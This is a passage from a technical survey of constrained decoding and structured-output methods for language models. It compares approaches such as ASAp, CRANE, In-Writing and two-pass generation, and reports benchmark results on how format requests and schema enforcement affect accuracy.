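In the yes-or-no example, the first sample would probably be "no", and its estimated chance would then fall from 1 to 0.01. The weights for the next sample would be 0.009 for "no" and 0.1 for "yes", so "no" would come up 8% of the time. Once the software had also sampled "yes", it would have the exact proportions. In general, the estimates start too high and approach the true values as samples accumulate.

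Real grammars have many more paths. Park and colleagues tested Mistral 7B on 36 problems, drawing 2,000 samples per problem with each method. Fifteen problems required short text-editing programs, such as one that turns "Nancy FreeHafer" into "N.F.", fifteen required logical conditions on binary numbers, and six required sentence parsing. They compared the average probability of the sampled outputs with the average under the target. The total squared error was lower with ASAp for text programs (1.24 versus 2.26) and logical conditions (0.80 versus 1.85), but slightly higher for parsing.

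ASAp did not consistently give better answers than constrained decoding. The two methods solved nearly the same problems. ASAp gave correct answers 38% more often on the logical conditions, but 73% less often on the text programs that both could solve. On one text problem, ASAp was right in 1,588 of 2,000 samples, compared with 12 for constrained decoding. On the initials problem, ASAp was right in 69 samples and constrained decoding in 363, because the bias of constrained decoding happened to favour the most likely program. Matching the model's probabilities helps only if the model gives correct answers a high probability. On some problems, ASAp was still far from matching them after 2,000 samples.

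*Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) explains that ASAp is slow because it must encounter each error before correcting for it, and the number of possible errors can grow exponentially with output length. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) reports that, on a full grammar for SQL, the database query language, ASAp took about 84 minutes to produce one sample, while a correction trained in advance took three to four seconds.

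Other methods aim at the same target. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, which *TreeCoder* (2025) describes as repeatedly revising a complete output. Sequential Monte Carlo instead keeps many partial outputs and periodically resamples them. *GrammarRL* (2026) trains the model itself on outputs generated under the constraint and rewards each output as a whole.

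### Why a model needs room to reason

Preserving the model's relative probabilities among the allowed outputs does not help if the grammar leaves no room to work out the answer. If a grammar allows only "yes" or "no", even exact sampling can return only the model's immediate guess. Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues (2025) argue in *CRANE* that this is a limit in principle.

The argument uses the problem of deciding whether a path leads from one point to another in a network of one-way links. A language model has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a fixed number of sequential steps before it generates a token. Earlier theoretical work showed that a fixed-depth circuit from a class called TC⁰ can reproduce this computation. The path problem is among the hardest in another class, NL. Theorists widely believe that the two classes differ. If they do, no such model can solve the problem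 for networks of every size when its first token must be the answer.

Generating reasoning before the answer removes this limit, because a model can carry out more steps by writing more tokens. Banerjee and colleagues prove that, for any computation of moderate length, some model can carry it out when its output is constrained by a grammar that accepts reasoning steps followed by a valid answer.

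The proof concerns what is possible as problems grow and does not predict any real model's score. It also covers only grammars with a finite number of valid outputs, which excludes schemas with an unlimited text field for reasoning before the answer. Such schemas give the model about as much room to reason as the extended grammar does. The argument therefore fits the losses in formats that put the answer first, but not those in formats that put reasoning first.

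Geng and colleagues tested a schema that puts the reasoning before the answer. They used Llama 3.1 8B and Kurt's prompts on the three tasks from the dispute over JSON. None of the four engines they tested lowered the scores. On GSM8K, the model scored 80.1% without schema enforcement and between 81.6% and 83.8% with it.

CRANE is also the name of the method that Banerjee and colleagues built on this argument. The prompt tells the model to put its formulas between double angle brackets, and the software watches for them:

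1. The model reasons without a constraint.
2. When it generates the opening brackets, the software starts to enforce the grammar.
3. When it generates the closing brackets, the software stops.
4. The switch can happen several times before the final answer.

They tested it on GSM-Symbolic, a set of maths word problems with variables instead of numbers, where the answer is a formula. These are the accuracies for five of the nine models:

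| Model | Constrained from the start | Free-form, step by step | CRANE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 22% | 26% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5 Math 7B | 29% | 29% | 38% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26% | 30% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 13% | 21% | 31% |
| QwQ 32B | 38% | 43% | 46% |

The first column mostly shows the effect of omitting reasoning, since those outputs averaged 17 to 36 tokens, compared with 131 to 269 for CRANE. Against free-form reasoning, which is a more informative comparison, CRANE gained between 2 and 10 points across the nine models, partly because more of its formulas were valid. For Qwen2.5 Math 7B, the valid share rose from 82% to 94%. However, CRANE cannot force a model to open the brackets.

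The grammar for FOLIO, a set of 203 logic problems, allowed reasoning inside comments. Llama 3.1 8B scored higher on this set when constrained from the start (39.4%) than in free form (32.0%), and CRANE raised the score to 46.3%. This supports the idea that a constraint does less harm when it allows reasoning.

### Waiting until the model has finished

CRANE also constrains any formulas that a model puts in brackets while it is still reasoning. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Before Constraining*, object that this can block useful operations, such as rounding, if the grammar for the final answer does not include them. In their method, In-Writing, the constraint starts only once:

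1. The model answers freely until it generates a trigger token.
2. The software then enforces the schema until the record is complete.
3. The program reads the answer from the record at the end.

The choice of trigger matters a great deal. An opening brace seems natural for JSON, but a model may also generate one in the middle of its reasoning, for example in mathematical notation, and the software would then cut the reasoning short. Nguyen and colleagues avoid this by using only the token with which the model would normally end its reply. These are the results on GSM8K, without solved examples and averaged over nine prompts:

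| Model | Free-form | Constrained from the start | Two-pass generation | In-Writing, brace or end | In-Writing, end only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 34.8% | 66.9% | 73.7% | 59.0% | 76.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 91.7% | 89.2% | 89.8% | 79.1% | 91.8% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 89.9% | 85.7% | 92.1% | 61.9% | 93.4% |
| SmolLM3 3B | 72.8% | 46.7% | 81.8% | 69.0% | 83.0% |

The reasoning was identical in the In-Writing and free-form replies, so the difference between those columns comes entirely from the answer extractor, which looked for the words "answer is:" in free-form replies. Qwen3 1.7B often left them out. Two-pass generation also started from this reasoning but used a much larger model, Qwen3 32B, to extract the answer. In-Writing scored one to three points higher than two-pass generation here and needed only 5 to 20 more tokens than the free-form reply.

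Constraining a model from the start sometimes worked better than In-Writing. On Shuffled Objects, Qwen3.5 2B scored 61.7% when constrained from the start and 50.5% with In-Writing. The paper's comparison for Llama 3 8B on GSM8K is also less direct than it looks, because its 48.9% for constrained decoding comes from Tam and colleagues, who asked for JSON but did not enforce it.

The last step can still change an answer. In one case, the model's reasoning ended with $52,500 but the recorded answer was "52", perhaps because the format allowed digits but not a comma. In another, the reasoning ended with 0 but the recorded answer was "30". All four numbers were wrong, but the same thing could happen to a correct one. Geng and colleagues give an invented example of a similar risk, in which a model about to write "89,000" cannot use the comma and produces "890000". The last step can also help, as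 when it turned "Helga" into the required option letter, A.

Nguyen and colleagues report much higher scores than CRANE's on GSM-Symbolic, such as 59% compared with 33% for Llama 3.1 8B, but the scores are not comparable. Nguyen and colleagues graded their outputs by hand and accepted different forms of division and rounding, while CRANE's scores came from software that checked whether the formulas were equivalent. The hand graders had some reason to be lenient, since several reference answers were faulty. One question asked for prices rounded to the nearest dollar, but its reference answer dropped the cents instead of rounding.

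### Drafting the answer first

CRANE and In-Writing leave the reasoning and the record in the same output. Reddy and colleagues separate them with draft-conditioned constrained decoding:

1. A model writes a draft in free form.
2. The same model, or a smaller one, receives the question and the draft and generates the record under constrained decoding.

This is two-pass generation with the schema enforced in the second pass. The software can also make several drafts, turn each into a record, and keep the record with the highest product of α values.

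In one example, the model had to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 and return a record with a single field for the answer. Ordinary constrained decoding returned 27, which is the value of 2x − 1. With a draft, it returned the correct answer, 14.

Reddy and colleagues attribute the improvement to higher α values. Without a draft, the model is likely to start with ordinary words, so the software has to force an improbable brace and field name. After a draft, the model is already likely to write the record. As the yes-or-no example shows, forcing a brace does not in itself favour any valid answer, though a model may predict less well after text to which it gave a low probability. But the draft also lets the model do the calculation before it fills in the answer, and the experiments do not separate this effect from that of higher α values.

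Drafts raised the score in all 24 combinations of six models and four benchmarks, from 32.9% to 43.5% on average. The table gives some of the results, including those on MATH500, a set of harder maths problems:

| Model | GSM8K, constrained | GSM8K, with draft | MATH500, constrained | MATH500, with draft | MATH500, free-form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 15.2% | 39.0% | 6.0% | 19.8% | 24.6% |
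| Qwen2.5 7B | 81.6% | 91.3% | 43.6% | 52.8% | 71.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.9% | 83.0% | 28.6% | 35.0% | 39.2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 86.4% | 95.2% | 47.6% | 58.6% | 76.0% |

On MATH500, the drafts recovered only part of the loss. Qwen2.5 7B regained about 9 of the 28 points it had lost. If its drafts were about as accurate as its free-form answers, many correct drafts must have led to wrong final answers in the second step.

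On GSM8K, one draft per question scored 78% on average, while a majority vote over 13 constrained answers scored 73%, so extra computation alone does not explain the gain. The second step seems to need less ability than the first. When a 7-billion-parameter model wrote the draft and a 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote the record, the pair scored about 91%, compared with 86% for a constrained 14-billion-parameter model.

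### Schemas that the software cannot enforce

All these methods assume that the software can enforce the schema, but it often cannot. Geng and colleagues collected 9,558 schemas from sources such as public code repositories and used most of them to test six systems. They distinguish three measures:

- Declared coverage is the share of schemas that the software accepts without an error.
- Empirical coverage is the share for which it produces an output that satisfies the schema.
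- The compliance rate is the second divided by the first.

The table shows empirical coverage for four open-source engines, all running Llama 3.2 1B. The GitHub schemas have 10 to 30 fields in the easy set, 30 to 100 in the medium set and 100 to 500 in the hard set.

| Engine | Function calls | GitHub, easy | GitHub, medium | GitHub, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 90% | 65% | 38% | 13% |
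| Guidance | 96% | 86% | 69% | 41% |
| llama.cpp | 95% | 75% | 57% | 39% |
| XGrammar | 93% | 79% | 52% | 28% |
| Outlines | 95% | 59% | 29% | 3% |

On the medium and hard sets, Outlines did worse than no enforcement. It accepted 72% of the medium schemas but often ran past the 40-second limit, especially when a schema restricted the length of a list. The closed systems from OpenAI and Google accepted far fewer schemas but complied with nearly all they accepted.

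An engine can also enforce the wrong rules. Geng and colleagues tested the open-source engines on the official JSON Schema test suite, which has 45 categories of rules. XGrammar allowed some invalid records in 38 categories, while Guidance did so in one. But Guidance rejected at least one schema in 25 categories, compared with three for XGrammar.

Every engine also blocked some valid records. This may be harder to notice than accepting an invalid record, which a later check can catch. If the engine blocks the correct value, the model has to return another one, and the record passes the check.

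Context-free grammars, the type these engines use, also cannot express some schema rules. For example, a schema can require every item in a list to be different, so whether an item is valid depends on all the earlier ones. *Good-Enough Structured Generation* names this problem and two others: tokens can straddle the boundaries between grammar symbols, and the number of states can become unmanageable. For instance, if ten required fields may come in any order, an automaton needs to distinguish 1,024 combinations of fields already present.

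### Checking the record and trying again

A simpler approach is to let the model generate a record freely, check it against the schema, and retry with the error message if it fails, as Verma did. On the same 9,558 schemas, *Good-Enough Structured Generation* found that this approach covered 95%, while popular engines covered as few as 50%. It typically took one to three seconds longer per schema. Models see a lot of JSON in training, so the result may not hold for rarer formats. Coverage also measures only whether a record fits the schema, so its values may still be wrong.

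Retrying affects probabilities differently from blocking. A program that samples again from the same prompt until it gets a valid answer is doing rejection sampling, so it returns valid answers in proportion to the model's own probabilities. In the yes-or-no example, it would return "yes" about 90% of the time. This no longer holds if the program adds an error message to the prompt before retrying, because the message changes the probabilities.

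The retry message also needs to name the real problem. In Verma's tests, 354 of 1,101 retry messages reported only that the output would not parse, although the record inside the code fence also broke the schema. Nearly all of these went to Claude Haiku 4.5. The model could remove the fence and fail again because the message had not mentioned the schema error. Verma suggests removing the fence before checking the record, but did not test whether this would reduce retries.

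Even an accurate error message may not help a model correct its output. *Failing to Explore* (2026) tested models on search tasks with an enforced JSON format, where a record could be valid but request an impossible move. Retrying without comment worked better than explaining the error, because models shown their mistake often repeated it.

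## Separating the effect of the prompt from that of the decoder

A developer who needs JSON usually asks for it in the prompt and also enforces it with constrained decoding. If accuracy then falls, either step could be responsible. In *The Format Tax*, Lee and colleagues tested the request with and without the constraint. In open-weight models, most of the loss appeared with the request alone. They call this loss the format tax and define it as the accuracy of free-form answers minus that of structured answers on the same task. Later experiments also found that the prompt matters a great deal, but their results differ on how much the decoder adds.

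### The experiment

Lee and colleagues tested six open-weight models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, and four closed models. Three of the four tasks have right answers: MATH-500, the GPQA science questions, and ZebraLogic, logic puzzles in which clues determine, for example, who lives in which house. The fourth, WritingBench, asks for longer pieces of writing, which GPT-5.2 graded.

The models answered in free form or in JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX, a notation for typesetting scientific documents. On the maths problems, every format put the reasoning before the answer, so the field-order problem from the 2024 dispute over JSON did not arise.

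Lee and colleagues used three prompts for each format. All three described the task. One added the format's formal grammar, another added two solved examples, and the third added both. They ran each prompt with and without constrained decoding, for six conditions per format. The effect of requesting a format is the free-form score minus the score with the request, and the effect of the decoder is any further drop under constrained decoding. They never enforced a format that the prompt had not requested, so the second figure measures only what a constraint adds to a request. A constraint on its own could have a quite different effect.

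### Scoring answers that do not parse

An answer counted as correct if its content was right, even if the format was broken. On GPQA and ZebraLogic, which are multiple choice, a fixed rule extracted the option letter. MATH-500 was harder to score because its answers can be fractions or expressions. A fixed rule rejected "10%" when the reference answer was "10", and "864" when the reference answer was "864 square inches".

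Such rejections were more common among structured answers. Lee and colleagues compared the rule with a model acting as judge, GPT-5.4 nano, and found that the rule had wrongly rejected 3.3% of free-form answers, 4.4% of JSON answers and 10.5% of Markdown answers. Using the judge instead reduced the average loss on MATH-500 from 10.1 points to 6.6, so about a third of the apparent loss had come from the answer extractor. GPT-5.4 nano was also one of the models tested, but the results on the other two tasks do not depend on its judgments.

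### How much each step costs

Lee and colleagues report an average loss of 3.9 points from the prompt's request for a format and 1.6 more from the decoder. The table gives averages over the three reasoning tasks, the four formats and all three prompts, with thinking off. The free-form averages are calculated from the paper's detailed results.

| Model | Free-form accuracy | Accuracy, requested | Accuracy, enforced | Valid, requested | Valid, enforced |
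|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 67.1% | 61.3% | 59.1% | 76.4% | 98.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.6% | 55.9% | 53.8% | 77.6% | 95.6% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 72.7% | 71.8% | 70.4% | 64.6% | 90.5% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 67.7% | 64.2% | 61.0% | 39.3% | 91.2% |
| SmolLM3 3B | 42.9% | 39.5% | 38.1% | 36.1% | 86.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 56.2% | 51.3% | 51.9% | 40.1% | 91.0% |
| All six | 61.5% | 57.3% | 55.7% | 55.7% | 92.2% |

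The six models, three tasks and four formats make 72 combinations, 39 of which showed a statistically significant loss. Only the request caused a significant loss in 24 of these, only the decoder did in three, and both steps did in 12, so 36 already showed the loss without a constraint. The count probably understates the decoder's effect, because a drop of one or two points on a few hundred questions is rarely significant.

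Enforcing the format raised validity from 55.7% to 92.2% but did not raise accuracy. *Inference for Reasoning Models* similarly reports that enforcing a schema made all of Qwen3 8B's function calls valid, up from 84.5%, but raised the share of correct calls only from 52.0% to 57.5%. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B already produced valid calls every time, and enforcement did not change their accuracy.

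A developer might still be better off with the constraint. OLMo 3 7B gave the right answer 64.2% of the time when asked for a format, but only 39.3% of its outputs were valid, and a program that rejects invalid records could not have used the rest. With enforcement, 91.2% were valid and accuracy was 61.0%. For that program, the increase in valid outputs would outweigh the three-point loss of accuracy.

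### What the averages hide

Constrained decoding lowered accuracy by 1.6 points on average, but this figure combines moderate losses with a few large gains. When the prompt gave Nemotron examples of XML without the grammar, its accuracy on MATH-500 was 44.9 points below its free-form score. Adding constrained decoding to the same prompt reduced the gap to 1.9 points. A few cases like this explain why Nemotron did slightly better overall with constrained decoding, while the other five models lost between 1.4 and 3.2 points.

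The grammar itself can also lower scores. The XML grammar that Lee and colleagues used for maths bars the characters < and > from the reasoning, so a model cannot write an inequality in the usual way. OLMo 3.1 32B lost 4.6 points on MATH-500 when the prompt gave this grammar and 14.1 points when the software also enforced it. Lee and colleagues did not test whether the missing symbols caused this drop, but averaged over all models and tasks, enforcement lowered scores more for XML (2.9 points) than for any other format. It lowered them by 2.1 points for JSON and not at all for LaTeX.

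More information in the prompt did not close the gap. Averaging the detailed results gives a loss from the request of about 4.1 points with the grammar, 3.9 with the examples and 4.7 with both. Individual results varied much more. Adding the grammar to the XML examples turned Nemotron's 44.9-point loss on MATH-500 into a 3.7-point gain. A developer using one model and one format could therefore gain a lot from trying several prompts, even though no type of prompt was reliably better.

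### Shorter answers and changed answers

Lee and colleagues suggest that requesting a format makes models write out less of their reasoning. They compared about 110,000 pairs of free-form and structured answers to the same questions. The structured answer was shorter in 71% of pairs, and the median change was 162 fewer tokens.

Correct free-form answers became wrong in the structured version least often when the two answers were about the same length. More than 40% became wrong when the structured answer was far shorter or longer. The pattern was nearly the same with and without constrained decoding, and it held in all six models.

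Question difficulty could produce this correlation even if length and correctness had no effect on each other. Hard questions tend to draw long answers whose length varies between attempts, and a model is also less likely to answer them correctly twice. To show that shorter reasoning causes the errors, an experiment would have to control the length, for example by requiring equally long reasoning in both formats.

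Many of the changed answers were probably noise. Without a constraint, 24.1% of correct free-form answers became wrong in the structured version. That alone would have lowered average accuracy by almost 15 points, from 61.5% to about 47%. Accuracy fell by only about four points, so many wrong answers must have become right. The models sampled one answer per question with full randomness, so two free-form attempts would also have disagreed on some questions, though Lee and colleagues do not report how many.

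In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan classified 81 cases in which one of three closed models solved a maths problem in free form but got it wrong with a long JSON schema. Claude Haiku 4.5 left out part of the reasoning in 20 of its 35 errors, which fits the idea that the format cuts reasoning short. GPT-4o did so in only 2 of its 21 errors and made arithmetic mistakes in 12. Shorter reasoning may therefore explain much of the loss in accuracy in some models and little of it in others.

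### Answering first and formatting afterwards

Lee and colleagues also tested two-pass generation. The table shows the average change from the free-form score, in percentage points, with thinking off.

| Model | GPQA, one pass | GPQA, two passes | MATH-500, one pass | MATH-500, two passes | ZebraLogic, one pass | ZebraLogic, two passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | −6 | +1 | −7 | +2 | −7 | +1 |
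| Qwen3 8B | −5 | +7 | −8 | −1 | −11 | +1 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | −2 | +8 | −5 | +3 | +3 | +1 |
| OLMo 3 7B | −5 | +4 | −7 | +1 | −4 | +2 |
| SmolLM3 3B | +3 | +4 | −10 | 0 | −6 | +1 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | −8 | −7 | −6 | +1 | +1 | +5 |

Compared with a single structured pass, two passes significantly improved 42 of the 72 combinations and worsened 2. The average gain was 6.8 points. Gains were most consistent on MATH-500, where 19 of 24 combinations improved.

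Some two-pass scores are well above the free-form scores. Qwen3 8B, for example, gains seven points on GPQA. Reformatting alone cannot make a wrong answer right, so the second call must sometimes have finished or corrected the first answer, or stated a letter that the extractor had missed. The gains therefore overstate how much accuracy was lost to formatting.

A model can also separate reasoning from formatting within one reply. Fan told models to think first and then write the JSON, and compared this with writing the reasoning inside the JSON:

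| Model | Free-form | Reasoning inside JSON | Reasoning, then JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89.0% | 54.3% | 82.0% |
| GPT-4o | 53.0% | 42.0% | 58.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 59.6% | 37.4% | 56.7% |

GPT-4o did better this way than in free form, perhaps because the prompt laid out the steps more clearly. The short free-form prompt told the model only to think step by step and then answer.

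### Thinking before the structured answer

Turning on thinking gave larger but less dependable gains. It significantly improved 43 of the 72 combinations and worsened 11. The average gain across all 72 was 9.2 points. On MATH-500, 22 of 24 combinations improved and none got worse, while on ZebraLogic, 13 improved and 8 got worse.

These gains include the general benefit of thinking, which also changes free-form scores. With thinking, Qwen3 32B's free-form score on ZebraLogic rose from 64.8% to 77.0%, while OLMo 3 7B's fell from 69.3% to 51.7%, possibly because it more often reached the 8,192-token limit. The format tax nearly disappeared in a fairer comparison, between structured and free-form answers that both follow thinking. In 17 of the 18 model-task pairs, the average difference was between a three-point loss and a four-point gain. In the other, Nemotron gained eight points on ZebraLogic.

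Asking for a format does not seem to change how models think. Questions that led to longer thinking without a required format also tended to lead to longer thinking with one (correlation 0.72). No more than 3% of the sentences in the thinking mentioned anything related to the format. The model has usually worked out its answer before it begins the structured part, so a shorter record does little harm.

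The results for writing were different. On WritingBench, format requests lowered the quality of the open-weight models' pieces. Two-pass generation recovered part of the loss, but thinking did not close the gap and sometimes widened it. A model can copy a maths answer unchanged from its thinking into a short field, but in a piece of writing the visible text is itself the answer, so planning it beforehand may not stop the format from lowering its quality.

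### The cost of a second call

Two-pass generation roughly doubles the number of tokens and adds another call's delay, which may be too slow for an application that answers users directly. Nguyen and colleagues' In-Writing method avoids the second call by starting to enforce the schema only after the model has finished reasoning.

Splitting a task over several calls can also lose information. In *The Decomposition Tax*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested pipelines in which each call after the first saw only the previous call's output. Gemma 3 12B solved 15.0% of MATH-500 problems in a four-step pipeline of this kind. It solved 55.5% when every step could also see the original problem, and 79.5% in a single call.

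Much of that loss came from what the early steps left out. In a three-step pipeline, one step listed only the quantities and the question, and hiding the original problem from later steps lowered Gemma's score by 36.5 points. Telling that step to keep "every relationship stated between" the quantities reduced the drop to 7.0 points. The risk should be much smaller in two-pass generation, because the first call passes on a complete solution. Still, Bu and colleagues' results are a good reason to give the second call the question as well as the draft.

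### Tasks where the format helped

The models did better with a format in some combinations, for several reasons. SmolLM3 3B scored 22.9% on GPQA in free form, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so limiting it to valid answers raised its score without improving its reasoning. In free form, OLMo 3.1 32B answered 16% of the ZebraLogic puzzles with a bare guess, which a required reasoning field prevented. Excluding those guesses removed three of its four gains.

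Nemotron often began a free-form ZebraLogic answer with a table and filled it in before working through the clues. Early mistakes then carried through the rest of the answer. The JSON format made it reason in order before answering. Here the free-form answers committed to a solution too soon, a fault more often found in badly designed schemas.

The gains of two closed models, GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast, look more like a real benefit of structure. Both scored 4 to 13 points higher on ZebraLogic with a structured format than with free-form answers. Lee and colleagues read 100 cases per model in which only the structured answer was right, and found that reasoning errors caused most of the free-form failures. Neither model gained on GPQA or MATH-500.

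Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro also improved when its prompt spelled out the JSON it should return. In *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026), its accuracy on 1,080 decision tasks rose from 95.5% to 98.3%. The gain came from one type of task, matching, where correct answers rose from 231 to 264 out of 270. On each of two other types, the model got one fewer answer right.

### Closed models

Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano showed little or no format tax on the reasoning tasks, whereas all six open-weight models lost accuracy on average. Lee and colleagues cannot say whether this is because the companies trained these three models specifically for structured output, or because of scale or other training. They also tested only four closed models, which is too few for a general claim.

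GPT-5.4 nano's accuracy fell by 59 points when the software enforced XML and by 28 points when it enforced LaTeX. The model filled fields with placeholders, such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" where the answer belonged, and its outputs shrank from 130–200 tokens to 50–90. It did well when the prompt only asked for the same formats, and when the software enforced JSON, so the decoder must have caused the loss. On an identical XML prompt with enforcement, the older GPT-5 nano scored 86.7% and GPT-5.4 nano scored 29.5%. Lee and colleagues think the newer model's training for structured output concentrated on JSON and did not carry over to other grammars.

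*Capacity, Not Format* seems to contradict the result for Claude Haiku 4.5, because Fan found that JSON lowered its accuracy on hard maths problems by 36 points. Two differences explain most of this. Fan first allowed 2,048 tokens per reply, and 49% of Haiku's JSON replies hit that limit. With 8,192 tokens, the limit that Lee and colleagues used, Haiku scored 84.0%, compared with 88.7% in free form. Fan's schema was also much longer. In a separate test, Fan varied the schema:

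| Model | Free-form | Answer field only | One reasoning field | List of steps | Full schema |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.0% | 89.7% | 90.3% | 86.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-4o | 56.3% | 17.0% | 58.7% | 54.3% | 42.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 59.0% | 53.7% | 58.3% | 47.1% | 36.3% |

When the schema had one reasoning field, like the formats Lee and colleagues tested, all three models did about as well as in free form. The finding that closed models show almost no format tax may therefore hold only for simple schemas. The token limit probably explains much of Haiku's drop with the full schema, but not GPT-4o mini's. GPT-4o's result of 17.0% shows a separate danger, that of a schema with no place to reason.

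Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept its accuracy with every schema in the original runs, scoring 93.0% with the full one. When Fan later repeated the full-schema test, the model scored 60% and 63%, although its other scores held steady. Fan attributes the drop to a change in the provider's service, which may be right, but nobody outside the company can check. The drop leaves some doubt about how reliably a closed model keeps its accuracy under a schema.

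### Evidence that the decoder matters more

*Inference for Reasoning Models* reached the opposite conclusion from Lee and colleagues. The book reports tests of three open-weight models on 200 GSM8K problems, with five runs each and thinking off:

| Model | Free-form | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 90.9% | 95.1% | 93.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.8% | 79.5% | 75.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.9% | 80.5% | 55.2% |

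Asking for JSON in the prompt raised two models' scores and lowered the third's by 3.4 points, while enforcing it in the decoder lowered all three. In an earlier run, Qwen3 8B scored only 27.2% in free form because thinking was on and the token limit cut off its replies before they reached an answer. If this error had not been corrected, JSON would have seemed to improve the model's score greatly.

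The two studies disagree less about the decoder than their conclusions suggest. For Qwen3 8B, the only model in both, enforcing the format during decoding lowered accuracy by 1.2 points in the book and 2.1 points in *The Format Tax*. Asking for the format in the prompt raised accuracy by 4.2 points in one study and lowered it by 6.7 in the other. GSM8K is much easier than the tasks that Lee and colleagues used, which could explain some of this difference.

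The evidence that the decoder lowers scores therefore comes mostly from Llama 3.1 8B's 25-point loss, which other researchers did not find. In the GSM8K tests described earlier, Geng and colleagues found that enforcement slightly raised the same model's score, and Yuan and colleagues found that the request alone lowered it by 24 points. Thus, of three studies with the same model and benchmark, one found that the decoder lowered the score, another that the request did, and the third that neither did. The prompt, the schema and the software must matter at least as much as the model, and one study's division of the loss between request and decoder may not apply to another system.

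### When a constraint cannot hurt

Most of the *In-Writing* team returned to this question in *Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva et al., October 2026). The paper proves that a constraint cannot lower accuracy if the prompt, expected format and reasoning stay the same and the constraint allows the correct answer. Constrained decoding divides the correct answer's probability by the α values described earlier, none of which exceeds one, so that probability stays the same or rises.

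The proof has limited scope because it is based on a measure of accuracy under which every answer outside the format is wrong, including those a person could have understood. Suppose "yes" is correct in the earlier example of a program that accepts only "yes" or "no". Blocking raises the probability of "yes" from 8% to 10%, so accuracy by this measure does not fall, but it also raises the probability of "no" from 0.9% to 90%. Lee and colleagues gave credit for understandable answers outside the format, so the proof does not rule out the decoder losses they measured. The proof also assumes that the reasoning is fixed, whereas a constraint on a whole JSON record applies while the model is still reasoning.

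The experiments covered ten open-weight models, including several from the Qwen3.5 family released in February 2026. Models still generally did worse when they reasoned inside JSON than when they reasoned freely first. Qwen3.5 9B scored 77% on Last Letter when it reasoned inside an enforced JSON record, and 91.6% when a second model converted its free-form reasoning to JSON. With the prompt and format held constant, however, constrained decoding was at least as accurate as unconstrained decoding. This supports Lee and colleagues' view that the loss comes mainly from what the prompt asks for.

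The largest gains came from constraints that revealed information about the answer, such as its length. On Last Letter, the software allowed exactly four letters, and on a new version with eight names it allowed exactly eight. These limits improved accuracy by up to 17.4%. The faulty four-letter reference answers described earlier may account for part of the gain on the original test, but the new version avoids them. A developer who knows that an answer must be a whole number between 0 and 999 can set a similar constraint, but in many tasks nothing comparable is known about the answer in advance.

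A format can also require a good deal of structure without obviously reducing accuracy if it leaves the model room to reason. *Prove What You Can* (2026) describes a system for logic problems whose schema starts every goal, deduction and verdict with a free-text reasoning field. Its accuracy was within 0.1 points of ordinary step-by-step reasoning on one dataset and 0.4 to 1.4 points higher on the others. Only 34 of 4,085 responses needed their format corrected. Unlike the step-by-step prompt, the schema also guided the model through a proof, and this guidance may have offset some loss of accuracy from the format.

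All of these tests score answers against a single ground truth. When many answers are acceptable, asking for JSON can also change which one a model gives. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) found this effect without using constrained decoding.

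## Small and base models under format constraints

Small language models can run on cheap hardware, but they often fail to return output that a program can parse. Neveditsin, Lingras and Mago tested small models on clinical notes in *Evaluating Structured Output Robustness of Small Language Models for Open Attribute-Value Extraction* and found that the larger ones returned parseable output more reliably. Small models therefore seem to have the most to gain from constrained decoding. In tests it makes nearly all their output valid, but many of the valid records contain wrong answers. Base models also depend heavily on a prompt that already shows the format, because they lack instruction tuning.

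### Repairing the format

*Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) tested five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks, each with its own schema. The tasks included generating nested records, calling functions, and extracting data from a receipt and a business card. The models answered without constraints and with each of two constrained-decoding engines, Outlines and XGrammar. The table gives the results with XGrammar.

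| Model | Valid, unconstrained | Valid, constrained | Content score, unconstrained | Content score, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 92.9% | 100% | 0.871 | 0.943 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 78.6% | 100% | 0.771 | 0.986 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 78.6% | 100% | 0.777 | 0.991 |
| Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | 92.9% | 100% | 0.929 | 1.000 |
| Qwen3 4B | 100% | 100% | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Chavan concludes that the constraint removes all structural failures but leaves a gap in content that depends on model size. The constrained scores rise with size, but the evidence for a trend is weak because there are only 14 tasks. A validity of 78.6% means three failures, and 92.9% means one. Qwen3 0.6B has the largest remaining gap, but one task could account for all of it, since 13 perfect scores and one score of 0.2 average 0.943.

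Qwen3 0.6B scored 0.2 on a task that required a web search and an email. It called only the search function, with or without a constraint. The output was valid because the schema required only one call. Llama 3.2 1B made both calls under XGrammar and got full marks, although the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." The scoring checked that the required parameters were present, but not that their values made sense.

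Much of the improvement in content scores under a constraint comes from better formatting. Without a constraint, Qwen3 0.6B and Phi-4-mini returned the prices on a receipt as text instead of numbers, and both scored 0 for content on that task. With the constraint, both scored 1. The models had probably read the receipt correctly even without the constraint, but the change is useful for software that needs a number.

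### Validity up, accuracy down

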